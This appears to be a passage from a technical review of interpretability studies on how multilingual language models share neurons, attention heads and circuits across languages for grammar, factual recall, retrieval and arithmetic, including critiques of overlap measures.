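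At step 1,000, the scores in different languages were weakly correlated. Most of the increase came by step 100,000, and later checkpoints looked almost the same. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons of this kind, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.5%. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and BLOOM-7B1 developed in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank don't report the overlap between different concepts in one language, so some of these neurons may respond to a broad topic, such as disasters, rather than to a specific concept, such as earthquakes.

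At step 1,000 of training, a classifier could easily identify the language of a text from any of the model's layers. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. Accuracy also dipped in the middle layers before recovering towards the final ones.

To test what the concept neurons do, Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 for a concept to their typical values and had BLOOM-560M generate text without a prompt. With neurons found in Spanish text, the model wrote mainly in Spanish at training step 10,000. At step 400,000 it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. The early neurons therefore seem to encode both the concept and its language, while the later ones encode only the concept, so the model defaults to a common language. Neurons found in Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so there is no sign of a separate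 early stage for this language, which had very little training text.

### What a crosscoder compares

Concept neurons are mostly about meaning. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features for subject–verb agreement in BLOOM-1B instead. A sparse autoencoder trained on each checkpoint would produce unrelated dictionaries, with no way of telling which feature in one corresponds to which in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ that three checkpoints produce on the same text:

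feature strengths = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + constant)

reconstruction of xₖ = Dₖ × feature strengths + constant for checkpoint k

All the checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, but each has its own matrix Dₖ, which determines what a feature contributes to that checkpoint's activations. A feature that exists only late in training will contribute almost nothing to the reconstructed activations of early checkpoints.

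Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, and turned these effects into shares. If the effects are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, for example, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The checkpoints came after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. These are four of the features they found in the middle layer, using English and French sentences:

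| What the feature detects | Languages in its strongest examples | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| The concept "boss" | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns ("who", "que") | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Proper nouns | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

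The first and last rows are consistent with multilingual features replacing single-language ones during training. The middle rows seem not to fit this pattern, because two multilingual features already matter at the first checkpoint. But the crosscoder may make early features look more multilingual than they were. It computes a feature's strength from the activations of all three checkpoints, so the later checkpoints can activate a multilingual feature even if the early model had no such feature. When Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints in pairs, they did find early relative-pronoun features that were specific to one language.

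They also counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was clearly higher at 341 billion. With only ten features per language, the small dip may mean little. The later rise came after accuracy had levelled off by 55 billion tokens, so the model's agreement features kept changing without a noticeable improvement in accuracy.

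Hindi and Arabic stayed more separate. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets, while its own important features carried more information about the object and the verb's aspect. This fits Hindi grammar, in which verbs sometimes agree with the object. Hindi made up only 2% of the crosscoder's training text. A crosscoder trained on so little Hindi is more likely to miss Hindi-specific features than shared ones, which would make the overlap look higher, so the low overlap is more convincing.

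### Whether limited capacity explains the merging

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the merging as compression. A model has a limited number of parameters, so once it can no longer store everything separately, training should favour one shared mechanism over several copies. If agreement took 100 neurons and each language needed 10 more for its own verb endings, ten languages would need 1,100 neurons with separate mechanisms but only 200 with a shared one.

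If this explanation is right, languages should start out separate and merge later, which is broadly what happened in BLOOM. Smaller models should also share more, but Boguraev and colleagues found no significant effect of size on transfer. BLOOM-7B1, which has nearly thirteen times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M, also showed the same merging.

The size comparisons weaken the compression explanation but don't refute it, because these models may all be short of space. Even BLOOM-7B1 was trained on about 48 tokens per parameter, so it couldn't have memorised its training data. Riemenschneider and Frank also cite Dufter and Schütze's earlier finding that too many parameters can harm a model's multilingual performance.

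Another possibility is that sharing is easier to learn. Once a model can detect plural subjects in English, a small adjustment might make the same detector work for Spanish, which could improve its predictions sooner than building a second one. The model would then share mechanisms even if it had spare capacity. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train several sizes of one model on identical text and compare how much each shares across languages at the same level of accuracy. They could also measure how early in training the sharing begins.

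### Earlier sharing in EuroLLM

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They asked it to translate single nouns while patching in activations for a different concept. One prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt). From a middle layer onwards, the researchers replaced the activations at the end of "seelik" with an average from prompts that translate "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish and Polish. If the model then answers "moulin", French for "mill", the averaged activations must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French.

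Körner and colleagues averaged activations across several languages, excluding English and both languages in the target prompt, and compared this mixed average with activations from prompts that copy an English word. For most language pairs, the mixed average worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, throughout training. It should have failed at early checkpoints if concepts had begun as separate codes for each language. The English activations had a small early advantage when the output was English, but did no better than the mixed average when the output was Chinese or Russian. The researchers conclude that language-specific concept spaces "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

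This is consistent with the BLOOM results. BLOOM-1B's language-specific features were most prominent at 6 billion tokens, and EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion, so EuroLLM could have passed through the same stage before then. EuroLLM's training data also included translated sentence pairs, mostly with English on one side, from which a model can learn directly which words correspond.

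Part of the patched model's advantage over ordinary translation comes from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better concepts. The French word "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and averaging over several languages removes the ambiguity. Patching therefore changed the answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", which counts as an improvement even if the model had learned both meanings.

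Two other models show why the timing of the first checkpoint matters. In Apertus 8B, a multilingual model whose first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, patching already worked at that point and improved little afterwards. OLMo-2 7B, trained on a largely English corpus, has a checkpoint after about 1 billion tokens. In this model, patching with the mixed average improved gradually, and patching with the English activations generally worked better, especially early on. A shared space can therefore develop slowly when other languages appear in the training data only by accident.

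### Copying before translation

To see the earliest stage, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. Half the text was English, and eight other languages split the rest equally. They added no translated sentence pairs on purpose, although web text contains a few. They tested the model on translating single words in all 72 directions between the nine languages:

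| Tokens seen | Result |
|---|---|
| 7–15 billion | Wrongly copied words make up as much as 56% of the answers |
| 9.5 billion | The model repeats a given word correctly 94% of the time and exceeds 90% on agreement in six European languages |
| About 11 billion | First correct translations between words with no tokens in common |
| About 37 billion | Translation accuracy reaches 32% at the end of training |

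Early in training, the model often copied the source word or a word from the examples in the prompt. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word, as when it translated German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable" instead of "erroné". Copying works when the two languages have similar words, so the model learned those translations first.

The model handled agreement well in six languages before it could translate any words without shared tokens. It may therefore have learned agreement separately in each language at first, as the early BLOOM features suggest. But grammatical number could also have become a shared signal before the meanings of nouns did. Körner and colleagues didn't look for agreement circuits.

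Researchers tried to estimate when the general translation mechanism formed by combining layers from different checkpoints. They took the first ten and last eight layers from the final model and the middle six from earlier checkpoints. With middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. They infer that the shared middle stage had largely formed by then, before the full model could use it well.

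The inference is weaker than the figure suggests, because three-quarters of the layers came from the finished model. In the first half of training, the results were about as good when the last eight layers, rather than the middle ones, came from the early model. Both tests replaced the early model's first ten layers with final ones. This suggests that those early layers were limiting the model's performance, but it doesn't show that the middle layers matured unusually early.

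### Training with and without a second language

All these models learned several languages together, so it is hard to isolate how learning one language affects another. Issam and colleagues trained small models based on GPT-2 on English and one of 15 other languages. Training lasted 64,000 steps, and the researchers added English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. They also removed sentences that mix languages, because these could have created links between the languages.

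They then compared the neurons for English grammar across models. This shows whether different first languages lead to different English neurons, but it doesn't directly test whether English shares neurons with the first language inside one model. The overlap rose with the grammatical similarity of the first languages only when English came later. Even then, the rank correlation with grammatical distance was weak, at about −0.25, which accounts for some 6% of the variation in the ranking. Models trained only on English showed no such pattern. The comparison relies on the models starting from the same random weights, since neuron numbering is otherwise arbitrary.

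The effect on behaviour was larger. Issam and colleagues counted the English sentence pairs that an English-only model judged correctly and a bilingual model got wrong. These errors were more common when the first language was grammatically distant from English. The rank correlation between grammatical distance and errors rose from 0.37 when both languages started together to 0.74 when English came last.

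The order of training mattered even when the amount of each language stayed the same. Placing a translation before an English sentence changed the model's judgements less when the researchers had mixed the two languages from the start than when they had trained the model on one language after the other. The models were the same size and saw the same amount of text, so limited capacity can't explain this difference by itself. Issam and colleagues also argue that the influence between languages isn't an arbitrary by-product of limited capacity, but they didn't vary model size, so they can't rule out that capacity contributes.

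*Double Trouble* (2026) compares English-only models with bilingual ones. In the main setting, both train on the same amount of English. In another, both train for 3,000 steps, but half of the bilingual model's steps use its second language. The internal spaces of separately trained models have no common axes, so the researchers used a set of English words to fit a map from one model's space to the other's, then measured how much the models' representations of English still differed.

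The baseline is how much two English-only models with different random starting points differ, which is somewhat. The bilingual models' hidden states for English differed from those of the English-only models by clearly more than this, and a more flexible map didn't close the gap. At the earliest saved checkpoint, the bilingual and English-only models already diverged by a different amount in their hidden states than in their basic word vectors, and this persisted throughout training in all eight language conditions.

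If the bilingual models had kept their English mechanisms entirely separate, their English states should match an English-only model's about as well as a second English-only model's do. The second language therefore seems to affect how the model processes English from early in training. This could be because the two languages share mechanisms, or because English moves into different directions that keep the languages apart. Fitting a direction that marks plural subjects on the bilingual model's English at each checkpoint, then testing it in the second language, would help distinguish these explanations.

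## Factual recall, retrieval and arithmetic across languages

In most of the grammar experiments, the model could do the task in every language compared. With facts and reasoning, a model often answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Japanese. If the two languages share a circuit, the Japanese question may not activate it, or the circuit may find the answer but the model may fail to put it into Japanese. The model may also have learned the fact only in a form it can't retrieve when asked in Japanese.

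### One question about Thailand

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, followed factual questions through Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. They used 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". After each layer, they read off the model's provisional answer with the logit lens. When the model answers a question like this correctly in Japanese, the usual path is:

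1. Between layers 10 and 20, attention carries information about the subject ("Thailand") and the relation ("religion") to the end of the prompt. Around layer 16, the provisional answer is often the English word for the relation.
2. From about layer 15, attention heads extract the answer. By layer 21, the provisional answer is "Buddhism".
3. The feed-forward layers from 22 to 27 turn "Buddhism" into 仏教, the Japanese word.

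Many prompts don't follow this path. The relation word was the top prediction at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Of the 508 correct answers in other languages, 123 had no correct English answer at layer 21. The logit lens also tends to be biased towards English words, so the path doesn't prove that the model recalls the fact in English.

An ablation gives better evidence that the languages share the recall step. For each type of fact, Lu and colleagues found the five attention heads that mattered most in English, then tested the model without them on prompts in other languages. Accuracy fell considerably on questions the model had previously answered correctly. On questions where it had failed to find the answer, removing the heads hardly changed the score of the right answer or of the wrong one it had given. The model therefore relies on the English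 heads when it succeeds in another language, and makes little use of them when it fails to find the answer.

### Where the answers go wrong

Llama answered 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. In 22% of the errors, the right English answer was the top prediction at layer 21, but the model didn't produce the right word in the target language. Lu and colleagues treat these errors as translation failures and the rest as recall failures.

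This division depends heavily on the choice of layer. At layer 20, the right English answer leads in 12% of the errors, and at layer 26 it leads in 51%. In some of the recall failures, the model may therefore find the answer too late to translate it. In others, it may answer in English, which counts as an error.

To repair the translation step, the researchers compared the model's average state on these questions with its average state when they asked it directly to translate the answers:

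translation vector = average state on translation prompts − average state on factual prompts

They added this vector at layer 21. To repair the recall step, they averaged the model's state at layer 3 over prompts that began with five solved examples, and added that average at double strength to prompts without examples. The same two vectors served every language and type of fact. Later, when they combined the two, they moved the translation vector to layer 25. These are the accuracies on new questions, in per cent:

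| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The gains in Chinese, Japanese and Korean are large, but the prompts may partly explain them. The Chinese for "The official language of Canada is" can continue with 什么 ("what"), which turns it into a question. The Japanese and Korean prompts can also become questions this way, but the French and Spanish ones can't. Lu and colleagues mention that before they added the translation vector, the provisional answer was often a nonsensical token such as "WHAT". That token makes sense if the model was treating the prompt as an unfinished question.

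The recall vector comes from prompts with solved examples, so its main effect may be to make the model give an answer. This would also explain why it raised English accuracy by 11 points. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors did.

### Errors in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used prompts that make this confusion less likely, such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". LLaMA2-7B answered 71% of their questions correctly across 12 languages, and BLOOM-560M answered 43% correctly across seven.

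One study compared a model's internal states for the same question in two languages, for questions with the same relation but different answers, and for questions with different relations. In LLaMA2, the states for different relations separated around layer 9, and those for different answers separated from layer 12. The states for the same question in different languages stayed similar until about layer 28 of 32. The model therefore seems to work out what the question asks, and then the answer, in a form largely shared across the languages.

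When LLaMA2 was given the question about Canada in Chinese, "Ottawa" was the leading answer in the middle layers, but its final answer was 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang, Adel and colleagues found the same pattern in other errors, where a wrong answer in the target language overtook the right one in the last layers. They conclude that the switch to the target language is the main point of failure.

Lu and colleagues found that most errors arise earlier. The two results are easier to reconcile because the groups did not study the same set of errors. Wang, Adel and colleagues focused on questions that the model answers correctly in English, which leaves out many facts it hasn't learned. Lu and colleagues counted every error, and their model answered only about 61% of the questions correctly even in English.

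Wang, Adel and colleagues also tried to bypass the last layers. For each language, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and fitted a linear map from a late layer to the final state:

final state ≈ W × state at layer 30 + b

This raised accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2, and a similar map raised it from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Both changes reduced errors by about 15%, so most errors either start before the point where the map is applied or need more than a linear map to correct.

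### Whether the fact transfers at all

A model can give the same answer in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this with English and Persian, which use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary. The researchers removed every mention of certain subjects from the Persian training text. When they tested the model in Persian with wrong options that were hard to rule out, they found very little evidence that the facts had carried over from English.

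This counts against the view that the model always has the knowledge and only fails to access it. But removing every mention of a person from the Persian text also removes the Persian spelling of their name, so the model may be unable to connect that spelling with the English one, even if it has a shared circuit for recalling facts. Keeping the name in the Persian text and removing only the facts about the person would distinguish between these explanations.

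### What the overlap figures count

Four studies from 2026 measure sharing in other tasks. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions that take two steps of recall. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, studied copying from long texts. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, compared the weights that matter for mathematics. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared sums in digits with sums in words. The figures they report count different things:

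| Task | Parts compared | How the parts qualify | Measure of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Attention heads | Ten largest estimated effects on the answer | Proportion of the ten found in all four languages |
| Copying from a text | Attention heads | Attention to the word the model is copying | Proportion of all qualifying heads found in all five languages |
| Mathematics | Individual weights | High activity on mathematics but not on reading | Jaccard score for two languages |
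| Digits and words | Feed-forward neurons | Top 1% by estimated effect on the answer | Jaccard score for two formats |

The 70% figure for two-step questions and the Jaccard score of 0.145 for arithmetic don't show that models share more circuitry across languages for factual recall than for arithmetic, because the amount of overlap depends on how it is measured. The ten strongest heads are likely to overlap more than a longer list would, and a model has far more neurons than heads. Requiring a head to qualify in five languages is also stricter than requiring it to qualify in two.

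### Two-step questions

Sun and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. In English, the model went from Faris to the United States and then to Washington. In Italian, it went from Faris to Canada and answered "Toronto", which isn't Canada's capital.

They found the important heads and neurons with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching:

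estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope

The slope is how quickly the answer score changes when the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one, and the slope is 2, the estimated effect is 0.6. This method estimates the effect of every component at once, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate is less accurate when the answer score's response to the activation is strongly non-linear.

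Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy on the test questions from 87% to nearly zero, while removing random heads had a negligible effect. Many neurons were also important in several languages, including one for "United States" and one for "Washington".

Sun and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is shared and that the heads send the Italian question to the wrong neurons. To test this, they amplified the "America" neurons tenfold on the Italian prompt and suppressed the "Canada" neurons just as strongly, and the model then answered "Washington".

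The intervention shows that the second step works in Italian once the country is right, but not that a head caused the original error. Attention heads copy information from selected positions in the text, so the early layers might already have written "Canada" at the position of the name, and the head might have copied it correctly. Replacing the state at the end of "Faris" in the Italian run with the one from the English run would help settle this. If the model still answered "Toronto", the fault would more likely be in the heads.

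*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) also traces the reasoning signal on two-step questions mainly to attention rather than feed-forward layers. It examines questions that the model answers correctly in several languages, so it complements a study of failures.

#### Training only the important heads

If the important heads cause the errors, training them should repair the circuit in several languages at once. Sun and colleagues trained different parts of the model on 2,000 Japanese questions that it had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. They then tested it in eight languages:

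| Parts trained | Accuracy in Japanese | Average over eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.99% | 15.34% |
| 40 most important heads | 20.28% | 18.64% |
| 100 least important heads | 17.05% | 17.58% |
| Whole model | 22.35% | 15.17% |

Training the top 40 heads helped in all eight languages and had little effect on tests of general ability. Training the whole model helped most in Japanese but cut English accuracy from 23% to 12%.

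However, training the 100 least important heads produced about two-thirds of the average gain, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on training the heads identified by the circuit analysis. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to format its answers. Training the top 40 heads still produced a Japanese score about three points higher, but with 1,000 test questions per language, that is close to the smallest difference the test can detect.

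Even after this training, the model failed on more than 80% of the questions on average, and on 73% in English. Wrong routing in other languages may explain some of the gap between languages, but most failures have causes that affect English too.

#### When the facts are in the prompt

Stored knowledge can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remains when the prompt contains the facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B-Instruct two documents with each two-step question. With both documents in the language of the question, the model scored 56 out of 100 in English, 49 in French, 44 in Arabic, 43 in Russian and 32 in Chinese. The score measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

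In English, the score fell by less than one point when the document for the first step was in another language, but by more than seven points when the document containing the answer was. French, Russian and Arabic showed smaller drops of the same kind. This fits the evidence that models are weak at converting answers into the target language. Chinese was an exception: its score rose to 40 when both documents were in other languages. The lower score with Chinese documents may partly reflect difficulty with reading them or with matching Chinese answers word for word.

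### Copying from a long text

Patel and colleagues studied how models find and copy information from a prompt. They hid a sentence in a long text from Wikipedia and asked a question about it, in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Each attention head received a score:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head tracked while the model copied them / tokens in the needle

The "needle" is the hidden sentence. A head tracks a token if it attends more to that token than to any other when the model outputs it. Heads with an average score of at least 0.01 over 600 tests counted as retrieval heads. This threshold is low, since a head could qualify on a 20-token needle by tracking one token in every five tests. The tests also used only three needles, placed at various depths in texts of various lengths.

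| Model | Attention heads | Retrieval heads | In all five languages | In one language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 203 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 183 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 1,024 | 212 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The percentages are shares of all the heads that qualified in at least one language. In Qwen, an average language has about 160 retrieval heads, and 117 of them (about 73%) work in all five languages. Five random sets of 160 heads would have less than one head in common on average.

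The shared percentage also depends on which languages are compared. Adding a language can remove heads from the common set but can't add any. When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen on seven languages, including Hindi, Dutch and Arabic, the shared fraction fell and heads specific to one language became more common.

As in the IOI comparison, some heads may look language-specific only because of the threshold. This explains Phi less well, because about 43 of its 55 single-language heads are specific to English. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is due to Phi's size and largely English training data. But a head can only score when the model copies the needle, so if Phi copies more reliably in English, its heads will also score higher in English. Comparing only the tests in which the model copied the whole needle would remove this difference.

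#### Copying the meaning in another language

Patel and colleagues also hid an English needle in an English text and asked for the answer in another language. They looked for heads that attend to an English word while the model outputs its translation, and called these retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen, the strongest retrieval-transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest ordinary retrieval heads are in the last three layers. For German, only two heads rank in the top 15 of both types. Feucht and colleagues found a similar distinction between heads that copy meanings and heads that copy exact tokens.

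The researchers then disabled 25 heads and gave the models arithmetic word problems, with the question and answer in the same language. Llama's average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 52.0% when the disabled heads were chosen at random, to 38.9% when they were the top retrieval heads, and to 6.7% when they were the top retrieval-transition heads. In English, where nothing needed translating, disabling the retrieval-transition heads cut accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%.

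These heads therefore do much more than translate. In some languages, removing them often made the model repeat itself or write nonsense. Repetition or nonsense was the main problem in 64% of Qwen's German failures on a general knowledge test, compared with 13% when the researchers removed ordinary retrieval heads. The large losses show that these heads are important for writing coherent text, but not that they form a distinct circuit for moving information between languages.

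### Weights for mathematics

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models, though it used only English prompts. Results for language may therefore not carry over to arithmetic, which needs its own comparison across languages.

Shomali and colleagues made one in English, German, French and Hindi, with two Llama models and Qwen3 4B. They scored every weight by its size and by the strength of the signal that passes through it:

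score of a weight = |weight| × strength of its input, added up over the examples

For each language, the weights that scored highest on school mathematics problems were selected, and those that also scored highly on reading or general knowledge questions were removed. The remaining weights partly overlapped between languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and well above chance in all but the first and last few layers. Other researchers found a similar pattern for features.

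English had the most mathematics-specific weights and Hindi the fewest, in line with the models' accuracy. Shomali and colleagues infer that the English circuit is more distributed and more resilient. A simpler explanation for the difference in size is that the method removes weights that mathematics shares with reading. If it starts with the top 1,000 weights for each task, an overlap of 700 leaves 300 mathematics-specific weights, while an overlap of 800 leaves only 200. A small Hindi set therefore means that mathematics and reading share more of their top weights in Hindi, perhaps because processing Hindi itself accounts for much of the activity in both. It doesn't mean that the model has less machinery for mathematics in Hindi.

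The Jaccard score also stays low when one set is much larger than the other. Shomali and colleagues give this as one possible reason why Hindi overlapped less with English than it did with German or French. Another possible reason is that the model handles languages other than English through partly separate weights.

Setting the selected weights to zero damaged mathematics much more than reading, so the method does find weights that matter for mathematics. In one exception, removing about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 improved its English score, mainly because the model followed the required answer format better. Strengthening the selected weights in the smallest Llama model helped mostly by correcting calculations, while its reasoning stayed much the same.

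The translations also kept the mathematical expressions unchanged. A Hindi problem and its English original can therefore contain the same calculations in digits, and some of the overlap may come from processing those digits. Researchers have to change how the numbers are written to find out how much of the overlap depends on the notation.

### Digits and number words

De Varda and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). For each model, they found the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest estimated effect in each format, and compared them with the neurons for digits:

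| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard score with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

A Jaccard score of 0.145 means that digits and English words share about a quarter of their top neurons, whereas two random sets would score about 0.005. Switching from digits to English words changes the format but not the language, and it accounts for the largest fall in accuracy, 51 points. Switching from English to Spanish words lowers it by another 18.5 points. Digits and Spanish words differ in both notation and vocabulary, so the low overlap between them doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

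Even within one language, the neurons a model uses for arithmetic can vary with the format of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. All three formats shared a small core of the highest-ranked neurons, but neurons further down the ranking were increasingly specific to one format. The measured overlap therefore also depends on how many neurons a study includes.

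#### Predicting which problems the model will solve

De Varda and colleagues then tested whether the model's use of the digit circuit predicts its success on individual problems written in words. For each problem, they added up the estimated effects of the circuit's neurons and called the total the problem's loading. They calculated these effects from the model's own answer, right or wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct one.

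The model almost always failed when a problem's loading was low, and succeeded more often, but far from always, when it was high. The median correlation between loading and success was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. This is a stronger link between sharing and accuracy than Gidi and colleagues found for verb conjugation, although they compared whole languages rather than individual problems.

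Activation patching supported the result. De Varda and colleagues took the digit circuit's activations from a problem written in words and inserted them while the model read the same problem with the plus and minus signs reversed. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and it was much larger than for random neurons.

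An earlier error may still explain why the model fails to use the circuit. If the model misreads "quarantaquattro" (forty-four), the digit circuit receives no usable input. Half the problems have three numbers and the rest have two, so difficulty could also affect both loading and accuracy. Comparing problems of the same length would help rule this out.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token can predict success better than the circuit does. In English, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in success and the loading explained 11.0%, but in Spanish the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. The circuit also has to be built from problems that the model can solve. When the researchers built it from 400 digit problems that Llama had got wrong, the loading hardly predicted success in any of the three languages.

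## Whether overlap proves a shared mechanism

In most experiments so far, researchers compare the locations of important components and treat high overlap between two languages as evidence of a shared mechanism, and low overlap as evidence of separate ones. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt both inferences. Two circuits can do the same computation with different components, and they can share components that have little to do with the task.

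### Different circuits for the same computation

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits that copy a word from earlier in a text. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should then produce the target word. This task is the same whichever words the prompt contains, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. There were five conditions: four frequency ranges and a mixed control set. Testing five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) with three samples of words per condition gave 75 circuits.

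In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ranges, which at first suggested that the models had partly different circuits for rare and common words. But in Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard score was 0.385 within a range and 0.366 between ranges, so two circuits for equally common words differed almost as much as a circuit for rare words and one for common words.

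Each circuit also worked on words from the other frequency ranges. In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit running alone was 88% accurate on its own range and 86% accurate on the others, and the gap was similarly small in the other models. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but show no reliable difference in what they compute.

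Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger, but the smaller circuits still left out something that rare words needed.

They also added each circuit's supposedly range-specific connections to the core common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this improved accuracy almost as much on other ranges (0.733) as on the circuit's own (0.756). But in every model, the improvement on the circuit's own range matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. So the added connections probably included some that two, three or four conditions share, which would also help with other words.

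In another test, they replaced a model's state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from a different range. The four larger models then gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, the swap worked best in the last layer, where the state may already contain the finished answer, so it provides little evidence about how those models reached it.

### The same test on agreement

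Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on English subject–verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The models had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Circuits for rarer and more common nouns generally differed about as much as repeated circuits for the same frequency range. A circuit's average advantage on its own nouns was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy, this time in all five models.

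A control experiment used ten tiny transformers to check whether the test could detect a real difference in computation. The models were trained on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. In six of the ten models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers.

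The circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard score of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the mechanisms are very cleanly divided.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, not language, so applying their result to English and Spanish is an inference. The result supports only the conclusion that low circuit overlap between two languages isn't enough to show that a model uses different mechanisms for them. It doesn't show that circuit differences between languages are usually superficial, because changing the language also changes the grammar, the word order and the way words split into tokens.

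### Connections and whole components

The result also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components, and the search keeps three of those connections. In an edge-level evaluation, those three carry the head's real output, and the other 97 carry its output from a corrupted prompt. In a source-level evaluation, all 100 carry the real output because the head belongs to the circuit.

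Source-level evaluation can make a very incomplete circuit look successful. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions both at source level and on their own. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in Pythia-70m and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4b. Much of the source-level accuracy came from extra connections that the search hadn't selected.

Most of the comparisons between languages list heads or neurons but not the connections between them, so they would miss a head that sends whether the subject is singular or plural to one MLP in English and a different one in Spanish. But comparing connections could exaggerate the difference between languages unless the search is repeated within each language, because the selected connections vary so much even within one language.

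### One task with several circuits

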